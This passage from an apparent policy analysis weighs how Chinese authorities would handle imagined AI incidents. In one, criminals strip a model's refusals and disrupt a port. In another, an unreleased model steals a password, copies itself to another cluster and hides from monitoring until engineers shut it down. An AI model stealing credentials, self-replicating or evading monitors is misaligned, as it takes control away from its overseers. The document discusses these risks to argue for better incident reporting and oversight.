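
In another imagined case, criminals download a Chinese open-weight model, train it to stop refusing harmful requests and use it to shut down a port in Southeast Asia for a week. Investigators find the model's name in files the attackers left behind.

Chinese censors could not suppress the news, because the harm and the investigation would both be abroad. Getting Beijing to accept blame would be harder. It could say that criminals are responsible for their crimes and that they misuse American models too. According to Martin, Anthropic reported days before Chen Yixin's article that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to look for unknown software flaws. If Washington made the accusation first, Chinese officials might well dismiss it as another attempt to hold China back. A complaint from a friendly government that had adopted Chinese models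 would be harder to dismiss.

China's emergency system would barely apply, because the reporting duty falls on network operators in China and the developer's own network would be working normally. The Foreign Ministry would speak for the government while the CAC and the industry and commerce ministries decided what to do about the model. They couldn't recall the model, but they could delay the developer's next release, make staged releases compulsory, or require a licence to publish the weights of the strongest models.

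Whether the new rules addressed the cause of the incident would depend on which of these measures China chose. China could introduce an export licence more quickly than compulsory testing of models with their safeguards removed, because it already has AI export controls. But an export licence would do nothing to stop attackers inside China.

Demand for Chinese models would also discourage strict limits. The port's defenders might need a capable model to repair the damage, as Hugging Face did, and the cheapest one without heavy restrictions could well be Chinese. Beijing would weigh the harm to one foreign victim against the effect of limits on many foreign users and on its own factories. It would probably restrict only the few strongest models, and perhaps only for a few months after each release.

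### A loss of control that stays inside a laboratory

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased model. The model finds an employee's password, copies itself to a second computing cluster and runs there for two days, hiding its activity from the monitoring software. Engineers notice the electricity use and shut the copy down. Nobody outside the company is harmed, and about a dozen people know about the incident.

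This case would be the most valuable of the three as a warning about frontier risk, but it is also the least likely to change policy, because the company might never report it. The model was never a public service, so the 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover it. The company's lawyers could argue that the episode caused no loss to society and so falls below the reporting threshold. The Emergency Response Law is broader, since it covers sudden events that "may cause" serious harm. But only people working for the company would be able to decide whether a model running on the wrong computers was such an event. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to Thorbecke, so regulators can't watch each developer closely.

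The company would have strong reasons to stay silent, since a report could delay its next model, frighten investors and help its rivals. If it did tell the government, the CAC would probably lead the response. The Ministry of State Security might also get involved, particularly if the incident involved foreign staff or stolen passwords, and could classify the details. Officials might then make sure that one laboratory fixed the fault properly, but no other developer would learn about it.

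The remedies for this are mostly proposals. Zhang and colleagues suggest a direct channel between frontier developers and the authorities, sharing of threat information among companies, and investigations that look for the cause without punishing anyone. They also propose that computing providers watch for models copying themselves. This would help even if the developer said nothing, because the second cluster might belong to someone else. Scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed whistleblower protection in their draft AI law, which could matter most when only a dozen people know about an incident. Beijing could also require companies to report near misses. This need not slow any product, but companies would comply only if they expected honest reporting to hurt them less than being caught hiding a near miss.

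### When tighter control means more AI

After an AI-assisted attack or accident, officials could easily promote AI more to gain more control, so an incident would not necessarily move Beijing from promotion to control. Chen Yixin's monitoring platform would need computing power and software, and his request for chip research would fit into any industrial plan. At the March meetings, the founder of 360, the chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin and a delegate from China Telecom all warned about AI-driven attacks and recommended AI for defence. Their advice is reasonable, but security companies also sell such systems.

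China's emergency ministry already uses an AI model called Jiu'an to oversee workplace safety and respond to disasters. An official called it the "intelligent brain" of the national command headquarters (Jiang, 2025, *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*). The South China Morning Post reported that the draft of the new Five-Year Plan promised to "deepen the application of AI in security governance", including in command and decision-making.

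Some of this spending would make people safer. A system that spots a failing agent early could have saved the patients in the imagined hospitals. But officials may spend much of the money on monitoring content, which they already know how to do. Chen put threats to political security first on his list, and the benchmark and the TC260 guide both give content a prominent place. If frightened people argued online about what had happened, the censors would have more work and a stronger claim on the budget. Putting AI into the command system also adds a new way for it to fail. If the agents in a city's hospitals and the model advising its emergency centre shared a fault, officials could lose both on the same day.
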